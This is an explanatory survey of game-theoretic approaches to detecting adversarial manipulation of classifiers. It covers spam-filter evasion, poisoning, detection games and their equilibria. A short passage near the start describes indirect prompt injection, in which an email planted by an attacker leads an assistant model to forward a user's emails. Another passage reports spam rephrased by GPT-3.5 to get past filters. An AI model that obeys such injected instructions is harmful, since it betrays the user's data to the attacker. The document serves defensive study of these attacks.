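# Game-theoretic detection of adversarial deception in machine learning

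## What it means for a learning system to be deceived, and what a game model adds

Game-theoretic detection of adversarial deception combines machine learning, computer security and economics. It concerns programs that classify inputs such as emails, images or network traffic, and attackers who profit when those programs make mistakes. Researchers model the attacker as a player in a game, with aims, costs and limited knowledge. They use that model to design a detector, a rule for deciding whether an input has been manipulated or comes from an attacker.

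Most of these programs are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam". People collect examples with known labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. The operator then deploys the model on new, unlabeled inputs. This method relies on the i.i.d. assumption that the training examples and the later inputs are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi point out in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* that malware authors break this assumption whenever they rewrite malicious code to get past an antivirus program. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) identified the underlying premise in *Adversarial Classification*: essentially all data mining algorithms assume that the process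 generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. This premise holds for images of cats, which look the same whether or not anyone has trained a cat detector, but it fails for spam because spammers change their messages to evade filters.

### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model misjudges it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an experiment in which researchers misled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Evasion outside the laboratory is often cruder. In one case from the taxonomy, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had manipulated. The attackers had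 cropped, masked or blurred images rather than use the optimization methods common in the research literature, which is what one would expect of people who weigh the effort involved and choose the easiest method that works.

Poisoning means altering the data a model learns from. Some intrusion detectors, for example, learn what is normal for a computer user from that user's past activity. An attacker who can feed the detector the right activity while it learns can teach it to treat an intrusion as normal. Zhou and Kantarcioglu's 2019 survey rates poisoning as harder than evasion, because the attacker usually needs privileged access to the training data. That judgement fits a company that trains on its own records better than it fits a language model trained on text from the open internet, where anyone can publish.

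Prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that a language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user. Suppose that a model helps someone manage email. An attacker sends that person a message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to the attacker's address, and the model, on reading the message, may comply. The weakness is structural, as Vassilev and colleagues explain: these models take in instructions and data through the same channel. (Their own term for this attack is "indirect" prompt injection, which sets it apart from attacks by the user who is typing.)

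### Detection, robust classification and anomaly detection

If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, a robust classifier still outputs "stop". A detector's job looks easier, since it may refuse to answer and hand the image to a person or a backup system. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines both tasks using an honest input x and a distance ε, which limits how far the attacker can alter x by some chosen measure. A classifier is robust on x if it gives the correct label to every input within distance ε of x, including x itself. A classifier with a "reject" option is robust on x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Without the requirement to label the unaltered x correctly, a program that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

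Researchers widely assumed that detection was the easier task, and many proposed detectors for that reason. Tramèr's theorem, covered in a later section, shows that detection is easier by much less than it seems.

Anomaly detection is a different task again because it flags whatever is unusual, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. A stop sign half covered in snow is unusual, for example, but nobody has manipulated it. Conversely, Vorobeychik notes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker can keep an altered input similar to examples in the training data so that it does not stand out. Rarity is therefore evidence of manipulation only to the extent that looking normal would take more resources than attackers can spare.

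### Error rates when attacks are rare

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of honest inputs that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it does not flag. To judge how far to trust an alarm, an operator needs to know both rates and how common manipulated inputs are.

Suppose a detector screens 100,000 inputs, 100 of which are attacks. It catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs.

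| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest inputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The detector raises 1,098 alarms and only 99 of them are real, about 9%. In general, if π is the share of attacks among all inputs, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Better detection hardly helps here. Even with d at 100%, only about 9% of alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.1%.

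*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions of ten records each, or 2 intrusive records in every 100,000. If the detector catches all of them and raises a false alarm on 1 honest record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the figure drops to around 2%. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff react to such odds, but he drew on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships to suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

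An attacker can change both π and d, which the formula treats as fixed, like the prevalence of a disease and the sensitivity of a blood test. A spammer who finds one wording that the filter misses can send it a million times, and the 99% detection rate that the operator measured last month then describes messages that nobody sends any more. The number of attacks also depends on whether attackers still find it worthwhile. A model of detection therefore has to include a model of the attacker's choices to explain where π and d come from.

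### The vocabulary of games

A mathematical game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. Each player tries to maximize their payoff, which is calculated after subtracting costs. The game must also specify what each player knows and who moves when. Here the players are the attacker and the defender, who chooses and runs the detector. The defender's strategies are detectors or detector settings, and the attacker's are ways of altering data.

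A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Suppose a spam message earns its sender 10 if it arrives and nothing if the filter blocks it, and rewording the message costs 3. The filter always blocks the original wording and always passes the new one. Sending the original yields 0 and the reworded version yields 10 − 3 = 7, so the spammer's best response is to reword.

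Now the defender adds a slow second check that catches reworded messages, and runs it on a random 80% of the mail. This is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. A reworded message now gets through one time in five and yields the spammer 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 on average, so the spammer does better by not rewording. Any checking probability above 70% makes rewording a loss on average, so the defender can discourage it without checking every message.

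This game is not zero-sum, because one player's gain is not always exactly the other's loss. The spammer's cost of 3 for rewording does not benefit the defender, and an honest email lost to a false alarm does not benefit the spammer. Many researchers still assume a zero-sum game because it is easier to solve. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, report the main objection, that the assumption is too pessimistic about the attacker's goals. The best-known offshoot of zero-sum thinking is minimax training, which searches for the model parameters with the smallest error after each training example has undergone the most damaging alteration that an inner optimization can find within a cost limit. Researchers usually measure this cost by the mathematical size of the alteration, but Vorobeychik observes that this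 is widely understood to miss the constraints real attackers face, such as the need for altered malware to keep working.

To predict play, game theorists look for an equilibrium, and the right concept depends on timing and information.

- A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone; it suits games in which both sides choose without seeing the other's choice.
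- A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player commits first and the other sees the commitment and best-responds, as when a company releases a filter and spammers probe it with test messages.
- A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs in which each player acts optimally on its beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule where it applies; it suits a defender who sees a message and has to infer who sent it.

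In a Bayesian game, at least one player is unsure of the other's payoffs or knowledge. The defender might assume a 90% chance that the attacker is careless and a 10% chance that the attacker is skilled, then choose the detector with the best average result under those odds. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the detector works and tailors the attack to it.

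Dasgupta and Collins's survey sorts the literature by payoffs, into zero-sum games and the rest, while the survey by Zhou and colleagues sorts it by order of moves. In the Stackelberg games that Zhou and colleagues cover, some researchers let the defender lead, while others let the attacker lead and the defender retrain afterwards. The choice matters because the leader has to pick a strategy that holds up once the other side has seen it. Experience with all of these models is also narrow, since spam filtering is the test case for nearly all the methods that Dasgupta and Collins tabulate.

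### Data that change because of the classifier

Engineers call a change in the data over time concept drift, and they correct for it by retraining on recent examples. A spam filter that retrains every month will keep up if people write more about tax in April. Retraining does not solve the problem of an adversary because, as Dalvi and colleagues explain, methods for concept drift let the data change over time but not as "a function of the classifier itself". An adversary changes the inputs in response to the classifier the defender has deployed, so deploying a new classifier changes the data again.

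The difference can change which filter a defender chooses. Suppose that filter A blocks 99% of current spam and filter B blocks 95%, with equal false alarm rates. A spammer can get past A by rewording, at the same cost of 3 as before. Getting past B would mean removing the sales link, at a cost of 12, which is more than the 10 that a delivered message earns. A defender who compares the filters on past data, however recent, will pick A. Once spammers respond, A will block almost nothing, while B will still block 95%. A defender who works out the spammer's best response to each filter before deployment will therefore pick B.

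None of this requires malice. Vorobeychik shows that nearly the same mathematics describes college applicants who pay for test preparation because an admissions formula rewards high scores. Economists and computer scientists study such cases as strategic classification. The spammer and the applicant both have a reason to change their data and incur a cost when they do.

A game model requires the defender to specify the attacker's payoffs and knowledge, and the defender may get them wrong. Equilibrium strategies assume that the opponent plays optimally, which Dalvi and colleagues thought highly unrealistic for spam. Overestimating the attacker can also reduce accuracy. In earlier work summarized in their survey, Zhou and colleagues trained one set of classifiers for attackers who could move an input anywhere within the valid range of its features, and another for attackers who lose some of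 the benefit of an attack when they alter an input too much. The first set lost accuracy when the actual attacks were mild, while the second performed well overall, whether the attacks were mild or severe.

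## A spam filter that reasons about the spammer's best reply

A defender who chooses a filter by the spammer's best response to it, as in the comparison of filters A and B, has to compute that response for every possible message. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues worked out how to do this for naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, and then derived the filter's best response to the altered mail.

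A naive Bayes filter estimates from labeled examples how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email, treating the words as independent within each class. To get the odds that a message is spam, it starts with the overall odds of spam and multiplies them by one factor for each word in its vocabulary. If the message contains the word, the factor is the share of spam containing it divided by the share of legitimate email containing it. If the word is missing, the factor is the share of spam without it divided by the share of legitimate email without it.

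### What each side gains and pays

In the main version of the test, the filter's payoff is 1 for each email it classifies correctly, −1 for each spam message it misses and −10 for each honest email it blocks. If p is the probability that a message is spam, blocking it yields p − 10(1 − p) on average and delivering it yields (1 − p) − p. Blocking is better when

p / (1 − p) > 11/2 = 5.5,

which means that the filter should block only when spam is at least 85% likely. A penalty of 1,000 for a blocked honest email would raise the threshold to 500.5. The general model also subtracts a cost for measuring each feature of an input. That cost would matter in counterterrorism, where measurement can take large numbers of staff, but reading a word costs almost nothing, so the spam experiments leave this part of the model untested.

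The spammer earns 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one that the filter blocks. The spammer loses 1 for each word added or replaced, so a disguise is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 20 changes.

### The cheapest disguise

Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum. Each word then adds to or subtracts from a message's log odds, and the filter blocks the message if the total exceeds the logarithm of 5.5. Call the excess the gap. The spammer's problem is to

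minimize the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in log odds ≥ gap,

with at most one change to each feature. If the cheapest solution costs less than 20, the spammer sends the disguised message. Otherwise the message goes out as it is.

When every added word costs the same, the spammer can add the most innocent-looking word, then the next, until the gap closes. Unequal costs make the problem harder. Suppose each added character costs 0.1 and the spammer has to close a gap of 4. Adding "linguistics" would lower the log odds by 4 at a cost of 1.1, while "syntax" and "verb" would lower them by 2.5 and 2 at a combined cost of 1.0, so the two weaker words are the better choice. This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues got around this by rounding the log odds to whole numbers. Their algorithm then finds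 the lowest-cost way to achieve each possible reduction using only the first word, then the first two, and so on, reusing earlier answers.

### The filter's reply

Spammers alter only spam, so most of the numbers in the filter's calculation stay the same, including the overall share of spam and the probability of each message among honest email. The one that changes is the probability of seeing a given message among spam. Write A(x) for the message that the spammer sends in place of x. The new probability of a received message x′ is

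P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x for which A(x) = x′.

The sum covers every original that the spammer would have turned into x′. It includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have sent x′ unaltered, either because it already passed the plain filter or because no disguise was worth making. The filter replaces the old probability with this sum and applies the same threshold of 5.5.

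Checking every possible original would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the easiest disguise for some original, it is also the easiest disguise for any message partway between the two. The filter can therefore work backwards from x′ one word at a time to see which changes the spammer could have made. In the experiments, adding up only the originals that differed from x′ by a single word worked well, and classification took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

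### An example with three words

Suppose that half of all email is spam and that the filter checks for three words. "Free" appears in 80% of spam and 10% of honest email, "prize" in 60% and 10%, and "agenda" in 10% and 50%. The spammer can add words but not remove them. Messages without "free" have odds of being spam of at most 2.4 to 1 and always pass, which leaves four kinds of message.

| Words present | Share of honest email | Share of spam, unaltered | Odds, plain filter | Share of spam, disguised | Odds, adversary-aware filter |
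|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 4.5% | 28.8% | 6.4 (block) | 0% | 0 (pass) |
| free, agenda | 4.5% | 3.2% | 0.7 (pass) | 32.0% | 7.1 (block) |
| free, prize | 0.5% | 43.2% | 86.4 (block) | 43.2% | 86.4 (block) |
| free, prize, agenda | 0.5% | 4.8% | 9.6 (block) | 4.8% | 9.6 (block) |

A spammer whose message contains only "free" can add "agenda", which subtracts 1 from the spammer's payoff but gains 20. Adding "agenda" to a message with both "free" and "prize" would not bring the odds below 5.5, so the spammer leaves that message unchanged. The plain filter catches 76.8% of unaltered spam but only 48% once spammers adapt. The adversary-aware filter catches 80% because it accounts for the fact that most spam containing "free" and "agenda" started out with "free" alone. Both filters block 5.5% of legitimate email, though they block different messages.

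### The Ling-Spam test

Dalvi and colleagues ran their main test on Ling-Spam. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues had built this collection in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* from 2,412 messages on a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that one of them had received. The spammer could add words at a penalty of 1 per word, add words at a penalty of 0.1 per character, or replace words with synonyms from a lexical database at a penalty of 1 per word. With the penalty for a false alarm set to 10, the errors were as follows.

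| Spammer's option | Plain filter: misses | Plain filter: false alarms | Adversary-aware filter: misses | Adversary-aware filter: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Add words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Add words, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replace with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words raised the plain filter's miss rate from 20% to 100%, and the adversary-aware filter brought it back down to 19%. The rate returned to about its original level because the 94 messages that had originally got past the plain filter needed no disguise, so the adversary-aware filter had no changes to undo in them. Synonyms were harder to counter, and about a third of the spam still got through, probably because synonyms replace the words that give spam away, while added words leave them in place.

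False alarms drop for the same reason that the first row of the example has a zero. Few spammers who reason this way would send an obviously spammy message unaltered, so an honest email that merely looks spammy becomes less suspicious. On Ling-Spam the drop is only two emails out of 2,412, but it matters more when the penalty for blocking honest email is high. On unaltered mail with a penalty of 1,000, the adversary-aware filter blocked no honest emails, while the plain filter blocked one, which reduced its average payoff from about 0.89 to 0.54, on a scale where a perfect filter scores 1.

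Androutsopoulos and colleagues warned that the mailing list was more specialized than most people's email. That probably helps a spammer who knows the filter, since a few linguistic terms would make almost any message look legitimate. But adding words also works on broader collections. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* that adding one well-chosen word to each spam message in Spambase, another public collection, raised the miss rate of naive Bayes from 19% to 50%.

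### How much depends on the assumptions

The altered spam in these experiments came from the same algorithm that the adversary-aware filter was built to undo. If spammers behave differently, the adversary-aware filter can do worse than the plain one. In the three-word example, if spammers never add "agenda", it accepts every message with "free" alone and catches only 51.2% of spam, compared with 76.8% for the plain filter.

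Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, measured a milder version of this problem. They let the attacker's estimate of the chance of being caught differ from the value the filter assumed. As the gap grew, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy, while a filter that assigned probabilities to the attacker's possible choices lost less. When the attacker behaved almost as predicted, the two performed about equally well.

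Real spammers may also have options that the model leaves out. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, took spam that the open-source filter SpamAssassin had caught and disguised it in two ways. Swapping suspicious words for milder ones from a fixed list got the spam past the filter at most 0.4% of the time. Having the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase the whole message worked 9.4% of the time with the original email headers and 73.7% of the time with minimal headers, though the second figure comes from only 137 emails. Rephrasing cost about 0.17 cents per email. The model's price per word and budget of 20 do not describe this attack, because changing every word costs little more than changing a few.

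The fixed list failed, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) likewise reports that replacing words with synonyms had little effect on neural filters' performance. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer did much better against naive Bayes, but the spammer knew the filter's estimate for every word and could choose each synonym accordingly.

This is part of a broader assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs and costs, and that the spammer knows how the filter works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the spammer's perfect knowledge unrealistic, although they showed that a spammer can learn enough from test messages to find disguises that take little effort. The knowledge is also unequal, because the spammer assumes that the filter is plain naive Bayes, while the filter is designed with that assumption in mind. In effect, the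 filter adjusts to the spammer's disguises, but the spammer doesn't adjust in return.

Finally, the filter has to learn its original probabilities from spam that nobody has disguised or planted. An operator who starts collecting data after spammers have adapted has no such sample, and spammers can also poison the training mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an attack on the filter SpamBayes in which messages filled with dictionary words raised the spam score of every word in the dictionary.

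### Why they did not compute a Nash equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, neither the filter nor the spammer could gain by changing strategy alone, so it would not matter which side moved last. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in a special case, where changing one message into another either costs the spammer 1 or is impossible. An algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages, but it requires the exact probability of every message, which neither side knows in practice.

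In general, the number of strategies makes an equilibrium hard to compute. With n words, each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible messages. A filter blocks or passes each one, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters. Three words give 8 messages and 256 filters. Five words give more than 4 billion filters, and ten give a number with 309 digits. In the worst case, the best general algorithms that Dalvi and colleagues knew of took time exponential in the number of strategies. An equilibrium also doesn't show how to exploit the mistakes of a spammer who plays badly.

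They left the general question open and computed one reply at a time, so each player in the main model adapts only once, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) points out. Later researchers proved that equilibria exist in several richer models.

### Why repeated play never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the word-adding game for many rounds. In each round the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's latest decisions and disguised the spam to get past that model. The filter then computed its reply. The filter did significantly better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average payoff alternated between two values and never reached an equilibrium.

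This happened because the innocent words that spammers added to their messages became common in spam and stopped looking innocent. Spammers dropped them in the next round, so the words became rare in spam, looked innocent again and were worth adding once more.

The three-word example has the same cycle. Against the plain filter, spammers add "agenda". The adversary-aware filter then blocks messages that contain both "free" and "agenda" but passes those with "free" alone, so the spammers' best response is to stop adding "agenda". Spam returns to its original form, and the filter's best response is plain naive Bayes again. The two sides therefore have no stable pair of strategies without randomizing.

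Better estimates would not solve this problem, because alternating best responses can fail to settle even for a simple linear classifier in a zero-sum game, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Suppose a feature averages +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 1 in either direction. The attacker moves the averages to −0.5 and +0.5. The retrained classifier reverses the sign of the weight it gives the feature, the attacker reverses the shift, and the cycle repeats. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which the classifier ignores every such feature, but alternating best responses may not reach it.

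Retraining faster may not solve the problem either. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) modeled lenders and loan applicants who keep adapting to one another. They found that faster retraining can lead to a state in which unqualified applicants who fake their data prevail.

The filter in the repeated game responded only to the latest round of spam. A filter trained on earlier rounds as well is more promising. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, added each new disguise to the training data and kept all the earlier ones. If the number of possible messages is finite, this process has to stop, because the attacker eventually runs out of new disguises. In their experiments it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds and appeared to do little harm to accuracy on unaltered data. In the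 three-word example it stops after one round, with a filter that blocks "free" both with and without "agenda". That filter still catches 80% of spam and leaves the spammer no other disguise, but it blocks 10% of honest email instead of 5.5%.

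## Simultaneous moves: Nash equilibrium and randomized detection

If both sides in the three-word example can randomize, there is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone, so the cycle can stop. Every game with a finite number of players and strategies has at least one such Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, and researchers have worked out each side's exact equilibrium strategy for some detection games.

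These games are older than machine learning. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone obeys a rule that they would gain by breaking, such as a treaty or a tax law. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends statistical hypothesis testing, which usually takes the data as given, to cases where the other side may have altered the data to hide a violation. The paper traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. One early version, by Dresher and Maschler, sets a customs inspector against a smuggler.

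### The classification game

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio apply similar reasoning to classifiers in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. The sender of an input is an attacker with probability p and an honest user otherwise. Honest users don't behave strategically, and they send each input v with known probability P(v). The attacker chooses an input and the defender chooses a detector, which flags some inputs and passes the rest. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand.

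Input v earns the attacker a reward R(v), and detection costs the attacker c_d:

attacker's payoff = R(v) − c_d if the detector flags v, and R(v) if it does not.

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays c_fa for each false alarm:

defender's payoff = −(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p) / p) × c_fa × (false alarm rate).

The factor (1 − p) / p is the number of honest users for each attacker, so this is the defender's payoff per attack.

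### An example with two inputs

Suppose there are two possible inputs, with rewards of 3 and 1. An attacker who is detected loses 4, and the defender loses 3 for each false alarm. Attackers make up 20% of senders. Honest users send the high-reward input 20% of the time and the low-reward input otherwise.

By flagging the high-reward input, the defender loses 4 × 3 × 0.2 = 2.4 to false alarms per attack, compared with 9.6 for the low-reward input. Catching an attacker gains the defender only 4, so the defender should never flag the low-reward input. That leaves two detectors, one that flags only the high-reward input and one that flags nothing. The table lists the attacker's payoff first.

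| | Detector flags nothing | Detector flags the high-reward input |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends the high-reward input | 3, −3 | −1, −1.4 |
| Attacker sends the low-reward input | 1, −1 | 1, −3.4 |

No cell is stable. If the defender flags nothing, the attacker sends the high-reward input. The defender then does better by flagging it, so the attacker switches to the low-reward input. The defender now incurs losses from false alarms without catching the attacker, and so stops flagging.

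Suppose the defender flags the high-reward input with probability q and the attacker sends it with probability a. The attacker earns 3 − 4q on average from sending it and 1 from sending the other input. These payoffs are equal when q = 1/2, and at any other value the attacker would always send the input with the higher average payoff. By flagging the high-reward input, the defender gains 4a per attack and loses 2.4, so it is willing to randomize only when a = 0.6. In equilibrium, the detector therefore flags the high-reward input half the time and the attacker sends it 60% of the time.

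This detector guarantees the defender an average payoff of −2.2, and no other detector guarantees as much. Always flagging the high-reward input would yield −3.4 once attackers adjusted, and never flagging it would yield −3. The detector's error rates are nonetheless poor. Out of 1,000 senders, 200 are attackers. Of these, 120 send the high-reward input, and the detector catches 60. It also flags 80 of the 160 honest users who send the same input. The miss rate is 70%, the false alarm rate is 10%, and only 43% of flagged senders are attackers.

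### Why the equilibrium takes this form

The example is not a zero-sum game, because the attacker gains nothing from a false alarm. But the cost of false alarms depends only on the detector, not on what the attacker sends. Adding the false alarm cost of 2.4 to both of the attacker's payoffs in the right-hand column of the table changes them from −1 and 1 to 1.4 and 3.4. The attacker still prefers the low-reward input by 2, so the best response is the same, and every attacker payoff in the table is now the negative of the defender's. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the same adjustment turns any version of their game into a zero-sum game with the same equilibria, which makes the equilibria much easier to compute.

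The equivalence also means the defender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and at least that much if the attacker plays something else. The attacker's payoff can differ between equilibria.

Their main theorem is that the defender loses nothing by using only detectors that apply a threshold to the attacker's reward. Such a detector flags every input worth at least t to an attacker, and the defender draws t at random. The proof has three steps.

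1. Both players' payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the probability of flagging each input.
2. In equilibrium, this probability never falls as the reward rises. If the detector sometimes flags an input, attackers must sometimes send it, since otherwise flagging it would produce only false alarms. Attackers use several inputs only if all of them pay equally well, so a higher reward has to come with a higher risk.
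3. A random threshold can produce any set of flagging probabilities that rises with the reward.

The result still holds for inputs that honest users never send, but they need separate treatment. Because of the theorem, a defender facing messages built from ten words has to consider at most 1,025 thresholds instead of every possible filter, a number with 309 digits.

The probability of each threshold follows from the second step. If the rewards in increasing order are r₁, r₂ and so on, then apart from the ends of the range in use, the defender sets the threshold at rᵢ with probability

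(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d.

In the example this is (3 − 1) / 4 = 1/2. The share of honest users who send each input doesn't appear in the formula, although it helps determine which inputs the detector flags at all.

That share determines the attacker's behavior instead. The defender is willing to flag an input only some of the time if the gain from catching attackers equals the cost of false alarms, which means that the attacker must send it with probability

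((1 − p) / p) × (c_fa / c_d) × P(v).

The attacker therefore scales up the honest distribution only on the most rewarding inputs. In the example, the formula gives 4 × 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.6 for the high-reward input. For the low-reward input it would give 2.4, which is too large for a probability, so the attacker assigns that input the remaining 0.4.

Rearranging the formula shows that attackers make up a share c_fa / (c_fa + c_d) of those who send such an input, here 3/7 or 43%. This share is the same for every input that the detector flags only some of the time, however common the input is among honest users. Better statistics can't help the defender tell these inputs apart, because the attacker has chosen them to be equally suspicious.

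### More inputs, other costs and extra features

Dritsoula and colleagues also compute an example in which a user can access a target up to 100 times. Honest users access it 20 times on average, following a binomial distribution, and 20% of users are attackers. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for a false alarm. Under their formulas, the attacker always accesses the target at least 23 times. The probability of being flagged rises by 1/120 with each access beyond 23, which offsets the extra reward.

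At 100 accesses, the probability of flagging a user is still only 64%, even though honest users practically never go that high. Dritsoula and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive. It happens because attackers hardly ever go that high either, so the defender would gain almost nothing by flagging more often. The defender would also lose almost nothing, so an operator could choose to flag every user with 100 accesses.

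Small changes in the cost of a false alarm often make no difference to the attacker's payoff. In the two-input example, the payoff is 1 for any false alarm cost between 1 and 5. Within that range, a higher cost makes attackers send the high-reward input more often, but the detector still flags it half the time. Above 5, flagging is never worthwhile and the attacker's payoff jumps to 3. In the larger example, the payoff also rises in steps.

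Defenders can also use the model to estimate how much an extra feature helps. In another of their experiments, a defender who already counted accesses to a valuable server began to measure how many of a user's connections failed, because scanning a network for weaknesses tends to produce many failures. The defender's payoff rose while attackers didn't know about the new measurement. Most of that gain disappeared once they knew and both sides had adjusted, but a test on past attacks would have shown only the initial rise.

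### Where the model applies

In this game, the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. This assumption fits a malicious app that collects personal data for a week before the store removes it, or a fake news publisher who has already earned advertising money. It doesn't fit spam filtering, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge, because a blocked message earns nothing. The spammer would then lose the reward of that message, whereas the threshold theorem requires the loss from detection to be the same for every input. Tax fraud also violates this condition, since fines usually depend on the amount evaded.

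Detection also deters attackers only if they lose something when caught. A 50% chance of being flagged deters someone who would lose an established account, but not someone who can open new accounts for free and keep trying.

### Equilibria without randomizing

The defender in the two-input example has to randomize because a tiny change in the attacker's behavior can switch the defender's best response from "always flag" to "never flag". If both sides could adjust gradually, they might reach an equilibrium without randomizing. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, find conditions under which this happens.

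They restrict the defender to a particular class of model, in which the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. The defender, whom they call the learner, chooses the weights. The other player stands for all senders of email together and chooses how to alter the training messages. Each player minimizes a sum of two terms:

learner's cost = classification loss + ρ_L × (size of the weights),

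sender's cost = loss from messages that look like spam + ρ_S × (distance from the original messages).

Here ρ_L and ρ_S are positive weights on the second term. If each player's cost is smooth and convex in that player's own choice, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded, and convex set, then the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

If a static prediction game has several equilibria, and the learner prepares for one while the sender plays another, both may do arbitrarily badly. The classification game doesn't have this problem, because in a zero-sum game, or one equivalent to it, strategies picked from different equilibria still form an equilibrium. Because of this risk, Brückner and colleagues argue that playing an equilibrium is rational only if it is unique, both sides move simultaneously, both know all the costs and options, and both minimize their own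 costs.

They prove that the equilibrium is unique if the two players' loss functions have the same curvature and the product ρ_L × ρ_S is large enough, along with a more technical condition on how costs vary between messages. For logistic regression, a standard classifier, a product of at least 1 is enough when all messages count equally. If the penalty for altering messages is small, with ρ_S = 0.1, the learner has to set ρ_L to at least 10 to meet this condition, which keeps the weights small. Brückner and Scheffer published an earlier uniqueness theorem in 2009, but Kanzow found an error in its proof. In experiments, the algorithms still reached a single equilibrium when the product was as low as a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

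Brückner and colleagues first tested the resulting filters against a simulated sender who played the equilibrium. They scored each filter by its F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and is 1 for a perfect filter. On messages from an email provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 before the sender altered the mail and 0.912 after. The equilibrium version scored 0.924 on unaltered mail, about 0.03 lower than ordinary logistic regression, and 0.925 on altered mail, about 0.01 higher.

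They also trained filters on old email and tested them on later email, without simulating the changes. The equilibrium filters did better than the ordinary ones, most clearly on the provider's mail, which covered 2007 to 2010. On a collection that covered only three months, all the methods performed about equally well. This test is better evidence than the simulation because the spammers were real, though email also changes for reasons unrelated to filters.

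The parameter ρ_S, which represents the sender's cost of altering messages, was hard to set. Changing it made almost no difference to scores on the most recent training mail, so the defender couldn't estimate it from past data.

### Randomized prediction games

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) puts randomness back into this model. Each player chooses a probability distribution and then draws a strategy from it. The learner chooses an average value and a spread for every weight, and the sender does so for every feature of every malicious example. An equilibrium exists under conditions similar to those of Brückner and colleagues.

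Rota Bulò and colleagues do not require the equilibrium to be unique. To guarantee uniqueness, the defender would have to increase the penalty on large weights or the assumed penalty for altering messages. Either change limits what one of the players can do in training, and the classifier's boundary around honest inputs may then be looser, which makes evasion easier.

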